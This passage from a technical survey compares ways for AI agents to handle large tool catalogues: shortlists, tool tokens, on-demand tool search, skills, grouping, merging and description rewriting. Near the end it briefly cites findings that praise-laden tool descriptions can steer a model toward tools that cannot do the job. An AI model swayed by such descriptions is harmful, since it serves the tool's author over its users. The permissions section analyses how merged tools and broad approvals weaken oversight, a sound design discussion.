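A fixed-length list misses any tool ranked below its cutoff. In a test on ToolBench, the retriever ranked the right tool between 6th and 20th for 76 of 600 requests. A fixed list of five missed all of these, while lists of varying length included the right tool for 16.7% of them, averaging only 5.7 tools on these requests. But the varying lists sometimes stopped too soon when the right tool ranked between 2nd and 5th. Overall, they included the right tool for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the fixed list of five and 77.3% for a fixed list of 20.

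These tests all assume that one tool is enough. The average task in AppWorld needs eight, so a list of five can't include them all, however good the retriever is. For most agents, it makes sense to start with a list of 10 or 20 tools and shorten it only if the model chooses better from fewer on the agent's own requests.

### Whether showing every tool leaves nothing to choose by

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to Anthropic's example of 58 tools, assuming that four of them suit the task. Even a perfect retriever scores about 1.7 bits when it shows the model five tools, 0.28 bits with 20 and zero with all 58. The paper calls this a collapse of selectivity and suggests that it explains why agents struggle to choose tools.

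The zero follows from the definition. A list of all 58 tools always contains a suitable one, and so does a "random" list of all 58, so P_obs and P_rand are both 1, and log₂(1) = 0. Even a model that chose correctly every time would not change the score, because the measure covers only what is on the list.

The paper's only test with a language model uses documents rather than tools. When the number of retrieved documents rose from 10 to 100, the model's accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic fell from 66% to 50% with BM25 and from 68% to 58% with a neural retriever. Each condition had only 50 requests. This suggests that extra text can reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a model chooses badly from 58 tools. In Xu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, several of the newest models did as well with 128 tools as with 8.

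### Tools as tokens in the model's vocabulary

Another approach is to add new tokens to the model's vocabulary to stand for tools, then train the model to write the right token as it would write a word. This needs neither a retriever nor a list of definitions to choose from. ToolkenGPT, from 2023, gave each tool one token. Yang and colleagues explain that it trained only the embeddings of the new tokens. ToolGen, which followed, trained the model itself. *LoSemB* (2025) lists ToolGen's four stages: creating the tokens, memorising the tools, learning to match them to requests, and practising whole tasks.

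Giving each tool its own token becomes unwieldy in a large catalogue. For the 46,985 APIs in ToolBench, ToolGen's method would enlarge Llama 3 8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens by more than a third. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each tool by a pair of tokens, each from its own set of 1,024. This adds only 2,048 tokens but allows 1,048,576 pairs. Tools tend to share a token if they have similar descriptions or were used together in past tasks. For instance, a weather tool and an air-quality tool could have the same first token. While the model writes a pair, the system blocks any combination that does not belong to a tool.

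ToolWeaver ranked tools far better than untrained search methods. On ToolBench's hardest requests, which need tools from several categories, it scored 88 for its top-ranked tool, compared with 81 for ToolGen, 18 for embeddings and 10 for BM25. The comparison with embeddings and BM25 is uneven because ToolWeaver was trained on 489,702 pairs of requests and tools from the same benchmark. ToolWeaver also completed 52% of the hardest tasks, compared with 36% for ToolGen, but both completed 53% of the tasks that needed a single tool.

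The training damaged the models' other abilities. Fang and colleagues tested these abilities using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 62.2% | 6.3 |
| ToolWeaver | 41.9% | 25.4 |
| ToolGen | 23.5% | 104.5 |

ToolGen did no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options. Using fewer new tokens avoided much of this drop in accuracy, but a 20-point loss would still be hard to accept in a general assistant.

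Adding a tool to a token system also takes more work, because it requires examples of the tool in use and another round of training, whereas a retriever needs only one new index entry. In *TInR* (2026), a token system chose correctly for 15.5% of requests involving new tools before further training and 59.1% afterwards. Its accuracy on the old tools fell from 60.6% to 58.3%, even though the researchers mixed some of the old examples into the new training. Changing the wording of existing tools lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.3% to 58.3%.

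Later methods reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) bases each new token on words from the tool's name or description, so training does not start from scratch. *TokMem* (2025) adds tools in five rounds and limits forgetting by keeping the new tokens from overpowering the old ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that tool tokens suit a fairly fixed set of tools where speed matters, and that retrievers suit large or changing sets. Retrievers therefore suit an agent connected to MCP servers, since a server's operator can change its tools at any time. Developers who use a commercial model through an API usually can't add tokens to its vocabulary anyway.

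## Letting the model search for tools during a task

With tool search, the model looks for tools during the task, whereas a retriever that reads only the user's message has to predict which tools the task will need before work starts. The model begins with a search tool and perhaps a few common tools. When it needs another, it writes a query and receives the full definitions of the tools that match. PayPal's system works this way. The model can search again at any step, so it can still find a tool that was missing from the first results.

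### One search from start to finish

Suppose an agent has the five servers in Anthropic's 58-tool example and the user wants to tell the team's Slack channel about a new bug. In Anthropic's version of tool search, the developer still sends all 58 definitions with every request but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. These are deferred tools, whose definitions stay out of the context until a search loads them. Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most-used tools unmarked, so that Claude can call them at once. The rest happens in four steps:

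1. Claude calls the search tool. Depending on which kind the developer chose, Claude writes either a regular expression (a pattern for matching text, such as `slack.*message`) or a query in ordinary words, which BM25 matches against the tools.
2. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and parameters in the catalogue. They return references to as many as five tools, unless Claude asks for a different number.
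3. The servers replace each reference with the tool's full definition, which Claude reads as part of the conversation.
4. Claude picks one of the tools and calls it, and the harness runs the call as usual.

After a search finds a tool, its definition remains in the conversation, so Claude can use the tool again without another search. If nothing matches, Claude gets an empty list instead of an error and can try other words. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools. Developers can replace the built-in search with their own, such as one that uses embeddings.

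### OpenAI's namespaces

OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends sorting functions into groups called namespaces, such as `crm` for customer records. The model sees each namespace's name and description from the start, but not the deferred functions inside it. MCP servers work the same way. In OpenAI's example, the model's search call names the `crm` namespace, and the service loads the function that lists a customer's open orders. The model picks from groups it can already see, whereas Claude has to come up with search terms.

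Deferring a function that isn't in a namespace (a group of functions) saves fewer tokens, because the model still sees the function's name and description and only the parameter schema is left out. OpenAI advises keeping each namespace to fewer than 10 functions. Developers can let OpenAI run the search, or they can run it in their own software, which helps when the available tools depend on the customer or project.

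### Why the prompt cache survives

Adding a tool to the list at the start of the prompt would invalidate the cache. To avoid this, Anthropic leaves deferred tools out of that list and adds each definition to the conversation at the point where Claude found it, while OpenAI adds new definitions at the end of the context. Everything before the new definition stays cached, and the service can cache the definition too in later requests.

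Removing a tool is harder. OpenAI warns that taking a loaded tool out of the conversation breaks the cache from that point on, so the tools a model finds tend to accumulate during a long task. In Anthropic's agent software, tools disappear when the software compacts the messages in which Claude found them, and Claude has to search for them again.

### The companies' own tests

When Anthropic launched tool search, it compared two versions of an agent with more than 50 MCP tools. With every definition loaded, the context held about 77,000 tokens before work began, 72,000 of them tool definitions. With tool search, it held 8,700, including about 3,000 for the three to five tools that a search would load. The reduction of 68,300 tokens is about a third of a 200,000-token context window, but only 7% of a one-million-token window.

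Anthropic also reported that accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. It describes the test only as internal "MCP evaluations" with large tool libraries and does not give the number of tasks or tools, the kind of search or the scoring method, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to other agents. The newer model gained much less. Claude Opus 5.5 might gain less still, since it did as well with 128 clearly specified tools as with 8 in Xu and colleagues' tests.

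When it launched GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported results on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark by Scale, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected. Tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. The reduction is smaller than Anthropic's partly because it is measured over the whole task, including messages and tool results that tool search does not shorten.

Savings grow with the size of the catalogue, because a search returns only a few tools however many there are. Microsoft tested its own version of tool search and measured savings of more than 60% with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000.

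OpenAI found that its tool search did not improve accuracy, but in Gillespie and Perry's independent test it raised GPT-5.4's F1 by about 8 points. The requests in that test did not name a tool, and a shorter tool list may help most with such requests.

### Defaults in current agents

Tool search is now on by default in Claude Code and in Anthropic's kit for building similar agents. *Scale to many tools with tool search*, from Anthropic, lists exceptions, including certain older models and connections through most proxies (programs that relay requests). Core tools for running commands and for reading and editing files are always loaded.

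An optional `auto` setting turns search on only if the definitions it could defer would fill at least 10% of the context window. The 55,000 tokens in the five-server example would exceed that threshold with a 200,000-token window but not with a one-million-token window.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows how much the details vary. The table summarises five of these agents.

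| Agent | Left out of the context at first | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deferred tools, including some built-in ones | Keyword search or exact name |
| Codex | MCP tools | BM25 search |
| Hermes | MCP and plugin tools, if they would exceed 10% of the window | BM25 search |
| OpenCode | The full text of skills; MCP tools in an experimental mode | A skill tool; scripts for MCP tools |
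| Mistral Vibe | Nothing, once the servers are connected | Not needed |

Hermes replaces the deferred tools with three permanent ones, one each to search for, describe and call a tool. OpenAI's Agents API defers MCP tools automatically but loads a developer's own functions at the start unless the developer marks them as deferred.

Deferred tools, like other hidden tools, may still be callable. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose model can call an MCP tool by its full name without searching for it first. One of Anthropic's sample configurations uses a single rule to approve all of a server's tools in advance, including tools that no search has loaded.

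### Describing the missing tool

Before Anthropic and OpenAI offered tool search, *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) proposed that the model should describe the tool it lacks. In the paper's example, a user who writes "debug my code" doesn't say that the agent must read the file, edit it and run it, but the model can work this out and ask for each tool when it gets to that step.

The model writes a short request with two fields, one for the kind of server and one for the operation. MCP-Zero uses embeddings to find servers that match the first field, then ranks their tools by:

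score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

Here s_server and s_tool are the cosine similarities for the two fields. Suppose one tool has similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another has 0.6 for both. The product is 0.36 in each case, but the final scores are 0.324 and 0.216. A very close match on one field can therefore make up for a weaker match on the other. By default the model gets only the highest-scoring tool, and it can reword the request if that tool is unsuitable.

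Fei and colleagues tested MCP-Zero, which lets the model search for tools during a task, on a collection of 2,797 tools from 308 servers. Loading all the tool definitions would take 248,100 tokens. On APIBank, an existing benchmark of tool use, MCP-Zero used 98% fewer tokens and kept accuracy high.

*SING* (2026) criticises the method because MCP descriptions are often vague or incomplete, so even a good request may not match the right tool. It also argues that a complicated need is hard to express in one request. MCP-Zero partly avoids the second problem by letting the model make several requests, but it can't match a request to a capability that the tool's description leaves out.

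### Amazon Prime Video's single starting tool

Engineering teams at Amazon Prime Video added their tools to a shared MCP server until it had hundreds, and agents began to choose tools unreliably. The Agentic AI Foundation's *100 Tools Down to 3* reports on a 2026 talk in which Billy Hickman and Lilia Abaibourova of Prime Video explained their solution. Each session starts with one tool, `find_tools`, whose description lists categories such as "operations" and "training". When the agent picks a category, the server notifies the harness that its tool list has changed, and the harness fetches the updated list.

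In one demonstration, a user asked a marathon training agent about last year's finish times. The agent called `find_tools` for the results category and received `get_marathon_times`. When the user then asked for a training plan, the agent called `find_tools` again, which replaced `get_marathon_times` with `create_training_plan`.

Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, this method unloads old tools, so the list stays short throughout a long session. But if the harness puts the new list at the start of the prompt, every change of category invalidates the cache. The method also requires a harness that responds correctly to the server's notice. Prime Video controls its own harnesses, but other developers may not.

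Hickman and Abaibourova acknowledged that each search adds a delay and that someone has to keep the categories clear, because agents have trouble choosing between overlapping ones. They planned to let agents describe a problem in their own words instead. The account includes no measurements of accuracy or cost, so it shows that the method works in a large company but not how much it helps.

### Agent Skills

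Agent Skills apply the same idea to instructions. A skill is a folder that explains how to do a type of task, such as filling in a company's expense form. As Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe it, the model receives the material in three stages:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and short description of each installed skill into the context.
2. If a description seems relevant, the model loads the full instructions from a file called `SKILL.md`.
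3. The model opens scripts, templates or reference files from the folder only when the instructions call for them.

A skill may tell the model which tools to use, but unlike a tool, it does not add a function. Good skills can help a lot. In SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark that Dong and colleagues cite, skills that people had selected for each task raised the average score by 16.6 points, although scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks.

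In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared loading every skill in full with loading one at a time. They hid a random code in each skill's instructions, so a model could give the right code only if it had the right skill in its context. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, the largest of the three small models they tested.

| Skills installed | Tokens, all loaded | Tokens, one at a time | Success, all loaded | Success, one at a time |
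|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,652 | 973 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 6,061 | 1,553 | 42% | 96% |
| 50 | 14,875 | 2,719 | 13% | 72% |
| 100 | Over the limit | 4,661 | 0% | 100% |

With 100 skills, the full text no longer fitted in the model's context window of about 32,000 tokens. Loading one skill at a time did better than loading the full text in nearly every comparison, but Qwen3-8B did worse with it when it had 20 skills, at 38% compared with 68%. Success with one-at-a-time loading rose from 72% with 50 skills to 100% with 100, which suggests that the success rate depended heavily on which other skills were installed.

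### When the model never looks

A model may fail to search for a tool it needs. In the basic form of Anthropic's tool search, nothing in the context mentions the deferred tools, so Claude may conclude that it can't do something even though a search would find a suitable tool. Anthropic suggests telling Claude in the system prompt what kinds of tools it can search for, such as tools for working with Slack, GitHub and Jira. Its kit for building agents also gives the model a summary of the available tools.

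Studies of skills give the best evidence of how often models fail to look. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill. The table shows how often five of the models opened that skill in each of two harnesses.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 86% |
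| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 65% |

The same model could open skills twice as often in one harness as in the other, so a low rate does not reflect the model alone. In another test, Han and colleagues installed up to 30 skills in Claude Code. Most of the drop came as the number of installed skills rose from one to ten, and in nearly all of the added failures the model opened no skill. It opened the wrong one in only a few percent of runs. When the researchers put a skill's full text in the context from the start, models used it more often but did not follow it much better.

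Encouraging models to open more skills can also lead them to open ones they don't need. Han and colleagues also wrote 53 tasks that seemed related to a skill's subject but did not require the skill. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely missed a relevant skill, were among the models that most often opened a skill unnecessarily.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how these problems affect finished work. They collected 34,198 public skills and tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

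| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, with the choice left to the model | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills that the model found by searching the collection | 40.1% |
| The same search with the right skills removed from the collection | 38.4% |
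| None | 35.4% |

The right skills raised the pass rate by 20 points when Claude was required to load them, but by only about 5 when it had to find them itself. Even when they were the only skills installed, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. The 20-point gain also overstates how much skills help, because some of these skills nearly spell out the solution.

Loading skills more often does not guarantee better results. Kimi K2.5 loaded a skill in 86% of runs when the right ones were installed, compared with 62% for Claude. Kimi's pass rate was about 39% whether or not the researchers told it to load them all.

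Short descriptions can also hurt performance when there are many of them. In *SkillBrowser* (2026), Qwen3-8B loaded the skill it needed 76.1% of the time when given 4 descriptions and 48.7% of the time when given 32. Its accuracy on the medical calculation tasks fell from 68.6% to 58.6%.

An earlier study, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026), found a steeper drop in accuracy with larger numbers of options. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose from lists of one-line skill descriptions, and their accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Similarity between skills mattered as much as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time, but when half of the 20 were near-copies, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably choose more accurately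 from 200 skills.

### When the search misses

Even when a model searches, it may not find the right tool. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of searching their 34,000 skills for the ones a task needed. The figures are the share of those needed skills that appeared in the first five results.

| Search method | Needed skills found |
|---|---|
| One embedding search on the task description | 47.0% |
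| Claude writes the queries, BM25 only | 26.6% |
| Claude writes the queries, embeddings only | 63.1% |
| Claude writes the queries, both methods and full skill texts | 65.5% |

Letting Claude write and revise its own queries added 16 points when it searched with embeddings. This supports MCP-Zero's idea that a model's description of what it needs is a better query than the original request. But a poor search method cancelled out the benefit. With BM25 alone, Claude found far fewer skills than a single embedding search did.

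Anthropic's built-in search offers BM25 or regular expressions but not embeddings. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, tested it on 25 everyday requests, such as sending an email to a colleague. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests with regular expressions and 16 with BM25. According to Stacklok, the catalogue in that test had 4,027 tools. In Stacklok's own test, Anthropic's search found the right tool 48% of the time, while Stacklok's product, which combines BM25 and embeddings, found it 98% of the time.

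Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and Arcade's sample is small. With 16 successes out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%. Still, the results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' comparison.

Keyword search did better in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark with 511 tools. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools they needed and called 81% to 83% of them, while a weaker model found only 70%. The smaller catalogue probably made the search easier.

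Developers can reduce these misses by writing tool definitions in the words people use to describe the task. Anthropic's example renames `query_slack` to `search_slack_messages` and describes it as searching by keyword, channel or date range. Starting every Slack tool's name with `slack_` also lets one search find the whole group. For a large catalogue, switching to a search that includes embeddings would probably help more.

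### When loading everything is better

Every search takes an extra step, in which the model reads the rest of the prompt again. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, gives a formula for when this pays off. It was written for sections of a skill but applies equally to tool definitions:

tokens saved ≈ Σ(1 − pᵢ)sᵢ − [(r − 1)B + rT]

Here sᵢ is the length of definition i and pᵢ is the chance that the task needs it, so the sum is the expected length of the definitions the model never loads. The number of requests is r, the rest of the prompt has B tokens, and the search tool's definition has T.

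Suppose B is 5,000, T is 500 and one search brings the number of requests to two. The overhead is 5,000 + 2 × 500 = 6,000 tokens. If the model needs four of the 58 tools in Anthropic's example, the search keeps about 51,200 tokens out of the context, for a net saving of about 45,200. With only eight tools of 100 tokens each, of which the model needs two, the search avoids 600 tokens but adds 6,000.

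Nakasuji tested on-demand loading on five sets of tasks, mostly with a GPT-5.5 system. The last three sets in the table involve many steps, and in their figures a cached token counts as a tenth of a new one.

| Tasks | Length of full skill (tokens) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions) | 2,000 | +48.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 8,100 | −35.6% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1,100 | −12.6% |
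| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 6,100 | −62.5% |
| SynthProc (artificial procedures) | 9,700 | −73.0% |

The increase on SearchQA is partly due to an instruction that pushed the model to load a section before answering. A version that showed short summaries first and loaded full sections only if needed cut input by 27.4%. On ALFWorld, longer outputs offset much of the saving. Nakasuji found no difference in the quality of the results, but the tests could not rule out a small one.

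Searching also takes time. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 50 skills, loading one at a time raised Qwen3-8B's average response time from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds.

Anthropic advises loading all tool definitions when there are fewer than about ten tools and the definitions fit comfortably in the context. OpenAI advises the same for a small set of functions or for functions that most tasks need. The limit could reasonably be higher with the newest models, since several of them chose well from 128 clearly distinguished tools and caching makes a fixed list cheap. Over 20 cached requests to Claude Fable 5.2, all 58 definitions would cost $0.76, while a search tool and a few found definitions (3,500 tokens in total) would cost about $0.05. Search therefore still saves money in an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

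A developer can also combine the two by loading some tools at the start and deferring the rest. Developers usually choose which tools to load by how often they are used, but the harm from missing a tool also matters. For example, an agent may rarely need the tool that hands a customer over to a person, but that tool should be loaded at the start because the model might never search for it.

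## Grouping, merging and rewriting tools

Developers can sort tools into groups, merge tools that do the same job, or rewrite descriptions so that the model can tell tools apart. Unlike shortlisting and tool search, these methods change the catalogue itself. Grouping helps most when the search for individual tools is weak, and it can hurt when that search is good. Merging shortens the list but can make permissions less precise. Rewriting descriptions has raised success in several tests, usually by 5 to 13 points, but it can make agents take many more steps.

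### Choosing a group before a tool

In a grouped catalogue, the model or a separate router first picks a group, such as email or calendar, and then a tool from it. Gillespie and Perry cite an early example, AnyTool (2024), which searches a large collection of APIs one level at a time. GitHub Copilot's chat agent adopted a similar idea in 2025, placing related tools in groups that the model can expand as needed. OpenAI's namespaces are also groups.

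Another version gives each group of tools to a separate subagent, which is shown only those tools. A main agent splits up the request and passes each part to the relevant subagent. GeoLLM-Squad, a system for analysing satellite data, works this way. The main agent then needs only a short description of each subagent, and long tool results can stay in the subagent's context. However, a subagent may have only the information the main agent passes on, so a missing detail can cause a mistake even if the subagent has the right tools.

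### What a wrong group costs

If the agent gets one attempt, its chance of reaching the right tool is:

P(right tool) = P(right group) × P(right tool, given the right group)

When Gillespie and Perry had a model choose among the 110 bundles in their office assistant, it picked a suitable bundle 83% of the time, so later steps could succeed on at most 83% of requests. If the second choice were then right 90% of the time, both choices would be right for about 75% of requests (0.83 × 0.90). Adding levels lowers the success rate further, since three choices that are each right 90% of the time are all right only 73% of the time. An agent that notices its mistake can go back and open another group, but this test didn't allow that.

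Choosing the wrong bundle was only part of the problem. This method's F1 was 47.9% with all 584 tools in the catalogue. If requests with no suitable bundle scored zero, the other 83% averaged only about 58% (47.9 / 0.83). The model picked 1.2 bundles per request, although the prompt encouraged it to include more. The average request had 3.2 valid tools, and some of these were probably in bundles it didn't pick, as when both Gmail and Outlook could send a message.

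### RS-Claw's tree of 104 tools

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw*, built a tree for an agent that analyses satellite images. Its 104 tools, whose definitions take more than 20,000 tokens, fall into five groups:

- **Index (12 tools):** measures of vegetation, water, snow and so on
- **Inversion (17):** physical quantities, such as surface temperature
- **Perception (15):** finding objects and changes in images
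- **Analysis (10):** trends and patterns over time or space
- **Statistics (50):** averages, areas, percentages and other calculations

The agent starts with a summary of each group. It calls `skill` to get short descriptions of the tools in one group, `doc` to get the full definition of one tool, and `call` to run it. It can repeat these steps at any point in the task.

In one question, the agent had to calculate how much of the Sahel showed drought stress in May 2023. It found a thermal inertia tool in the inversion group and a percentage tool in the statistics group. It ran the first on ten daily images and the second on the results, and got the right answer, 70.92%. When the same model could see all 104 tools, it processed only one day's image, then tried several unsuitable tools and never reached an answer.

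Liu and colleagues tested three models on 234 multiple-choice questions. They compared the tree with showing every tool and with a retriever that picked 19 tools from the question and always added one for listing files. These are the results when the agent had to plan its own steps:

| Model | Correct, all tools | Correct, retriever | Correct, tree | Tokens, all tools | Tokens, retriever | Tokens, tree |
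|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 59.2% | 68.7% | 134,000 | 39,000 | 107,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 352,000 | 112,000 | 158,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.6% | 20.2% | 33.1% | 502,000 | 105,000 | 71,000 |

(Tokens are input tokens per question.)

The weakest model gained the most. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher with the tree than when it was shown every tool. That is a difference of seven questions, which could be chance, and the tree cut its token use by only 20%. The retriever did worse than the tree with every model, but it searched only once, before the work began. The test therefore doesn't show that a tree beats tool search, which, like the tree, the model can use repeatedly.

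The model has to be able to tell which group contains the tool it needs. When Liu and colleagues assigned tools to the five groups at random, Qwen3-32B kept opening the wrong groups, so its accuracy fell to 23.2% and it used 43% more tokens.

The value of the top level is less clear. In another version, the model saw the names and short descriptions of all 104 tools from the start. It used more of the tools that the questions required (58%, compared with 50% for the full tree) but got only 25.8% of answers right. Liu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a lack of room to reason, but that explanation is hard to believe because this version added fewer than 500 tokens to the average request.

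Whether a tree is worthwhile also depends on which tools are in the catalogue. When the catalogue held only tools that the questions needed, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with all of them visible (36.5%) than with the tree (33.5%). After 20 tools from the same field were added, it did better with the tree (36.1%) than with all tools visible (28.3%). Adding 130 unrelated tools to the full set of 104 lowered accuracy with the tree from 33.1% to 28.3%, but had little effect when all tools were visible, which again suggests that similar tools do more harm than unrelated ones.

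Experts defined the five groups by hand, so someone has to revise them as the catalogue changes. The groups are also uneven, with almost half of the tools under statistics.

### Why grouping helped in one test and hurt in another

Xu and colleagues also tested retrieval from a large catalogue, separately from their experiments with 8 to 128 visible tools. With 2,048 tools in the catalogue, choosing the service first raised the share of shortlists that contained the required tools from 19.4% to 77.8%. Yet Gillespie and Perry found that retrieving whole groups gave an F1 score 2 to 4 points lower than retrieving single tools. The two studies compared different things:

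| | Xu and colleagues | Gillespie and Perry |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 2,048 synthetic functions | 584 tools from an office assistant |
| Search for single tools | Matches words | Compares embeddings |
| Search by group | Picks a service, then ranks its tools | Picks five bundles and shows all their tools |
| Length of the list | 16 tools in both cases | 20 single tools, or about 30 from bundles |
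| Measure | Whether the list has the required tools | F1 of the model's choices |

Xu and colleagues' grouped search replaced a very weak word search. Many functions in their benchmark are near-copies that share most of their words, so a word search can easily fill 16 places with the wrong functions. Choosing the service first rules out every function from the other services. Gillespie and Perry's embedding search already found most of the right tools, so grouping had less room to improve the results. Opening five whole bundles also brought in many tools the request didn't need.

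About 2 points of the single-tool search's lead came from listing the most likely tools first.

The gain in Xu and colleagues' test is large, but the benchmark has only 36 groups of tasks, and the percentages correspond to 7 and 28 of them. Testing 21 model configurations added no evidence about retrieval, because neither search method used the model. Grouping reduced the effect of catalogue size but didn't remove it. As the catalogue grew from 32 tools to 2,048, task success fell by 21.6 points with the grouped search and 79.6 points with the word search.

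Neither study tested grouping with both kinds of search on the same catalogue. Grouping most likely makes up for a poor search for single tools, so a developer with a good embedding search should try it on single tools first. For a large catalogue, grouping is still better than showing every tool. Gillespie and Perry's three grouped methods scored 6 to 8 points higher than showing all 584. But OpenAI's grouped search lowered F1 by 6.3 points in a catalogue of only ten bundles.

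### Merging near-duplicates

If a catalogue has three tools for searching email, a developer can replace them with one `search_email` tool that has an `account` parameter. The developer has to confirm that the tools do the same job, write a definition that covers all of them, and have the harness pass each call to the right service. Gillespie and Perry mention ToolScope (2026), which merges similar tools in the catalogue and filters tools to suit the context. They suggest removing duplicates as one way to narrow the confusion gap, which better retrieval can't close.

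Merging interchangeable tools would probably raise the recall scores more than it would help users. A model would no longer lose recall for calling only one of them, but in the tests GPT-5.4 rarely chose a wrong tool that closely resembled the right one.

Tools that look like duplicates may also differ in ways that matter, as the public tools named `send_email` do. If one can copy a second person on an email and another can't, a merged tool has to keep that option and explain which accounts support it. Dropping the option would shorten the list but make the agent less capable.

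### One tool for a whole task

A developer can also replace several low-level tools with one that does a complete task. For example, `refund_order` could look up an order, check the refund policy, return the money and email the customer. The model makes one call instead of four, and the intermediate results don't have to pass through its context.

Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on tasks in which each record points to the next. When the model made every call itself, success fell from 91% with 2 calls to 85% with 14, and to zero with 30. They then added a controller, an ordinary program that follows the chain of records and makes the calls. In a separate test on 24 new tasks that needed 30 calls, the results were:

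| | Model makes every call | Controller follows the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 96.6% |
| Calls made by the model | 18.9 | 1.2 |
| Calls made by the controller | 0 | 28.7 |
| Tokens per task | 130,000 | 21,000 |

The zero is partly due to the harness, which limited each task to 128,000 tokens. The model exceeded that limit in 389 of 408 runs and might have finished some of them with a higher limit. For tasks that needed only two calls, the controller made almost no difference (97.4% compared with 96.7%).

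These tasks were also easy to automate, because every record included the next service and the exact query to use. A fixed program can't replace the model where the next step requires judgement, such as deciding whether a complaint justifies a refund. Task-level tools therefore suit routines that people already carry out in the same order each time.

### What merging does to permissions

Merging narrow tools can make an agent harder to oversee. For example, a developer might merge `read_email`, `send_email` and `delete_email` into `manage_email`, with a parameter called `action`. To let the agent read mail but not send it, the harness then has to check `action` in every call, and anyone reading the log has to check it too.

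RS-Claw's interface is an extreme case, because the agent runs all 104 tools through `call`. A user who approved `call` once by name would approve every tool behind it. That matters little for calculations on satellite images, but in an office assistant with the same design, one approval could cover both a calendar search and a bank transfer.

A task-level tool can narrow an agent's permissions. An agent with `refund_order` doesn't need access to the general payment and email tools, and the tool's code can cap the amount and allow refunds only to the original card. These limits protect the company only if the agent can no longer call the general tools. One approval covers both the refund and the email, so a person who wants to read the email before it goes out needs a separate approval step.

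Merging therefore weakens oversight least when the original tools have the same effects and need the same permissions. Three tools that each search a different email account are reasonable candidates if the agent is allowed to search all three accounts. Reading and sending are better kept as separate tools, even if this makes the list longer.

### Defects in tool descriptions

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. They used a language model to score each description on six components and found at least one defect in 97.1%. More than half (56%) did not clearly state the tool's purpose, and many omitted its limitations, gave no advice on when to use it, or left parameters unexplained. Weakness in a single component was enough to count as a defect, which makes the 97.1% less alarming.

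According to its description, one Yahoo Finance tool takes either a `period` or "start and end", but the description doesn't list the start and end as parameters or give a date format. A model asked about last March may therefore request several years of prices. A modified version lists `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format, so the model can request only the relevant days.

Hasan and colleagues then had a language model fill in every component and tested agents on the MCP-Universe benchmark. Across combinations of models and subject areas, the fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 points and the number of steps by a median of 67%. Performance got worse in about one in six cases.

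Shorter tool descriptions often worked as well as the full ones, and removing the examples made no measurable difference. No one combination of components was best for every model and subject, so a developer has to test which ones improve results enough to justify the tokens they use.

Task success is a better test of a new tool description than how often a model chooses the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions (2026)* reports that servers with descriptions that met its quality standard had a 72% chance of being chosen when competing with equivalent servers, against a baseline of 20%. But Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description can greatly increase a tool's use over its rivals. The experiments with praise showed that a model may choose a tool more often even when the tool can't do the job.

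### Rewriting descriptions automatically

Rewriting thousands of tool descriptions by hand would take a long time. Some automatic methods run an agent with each tool, record the agent's mistakes and revise the description, but they have to repeat this for every new tool. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite descriptions without these trial runs.

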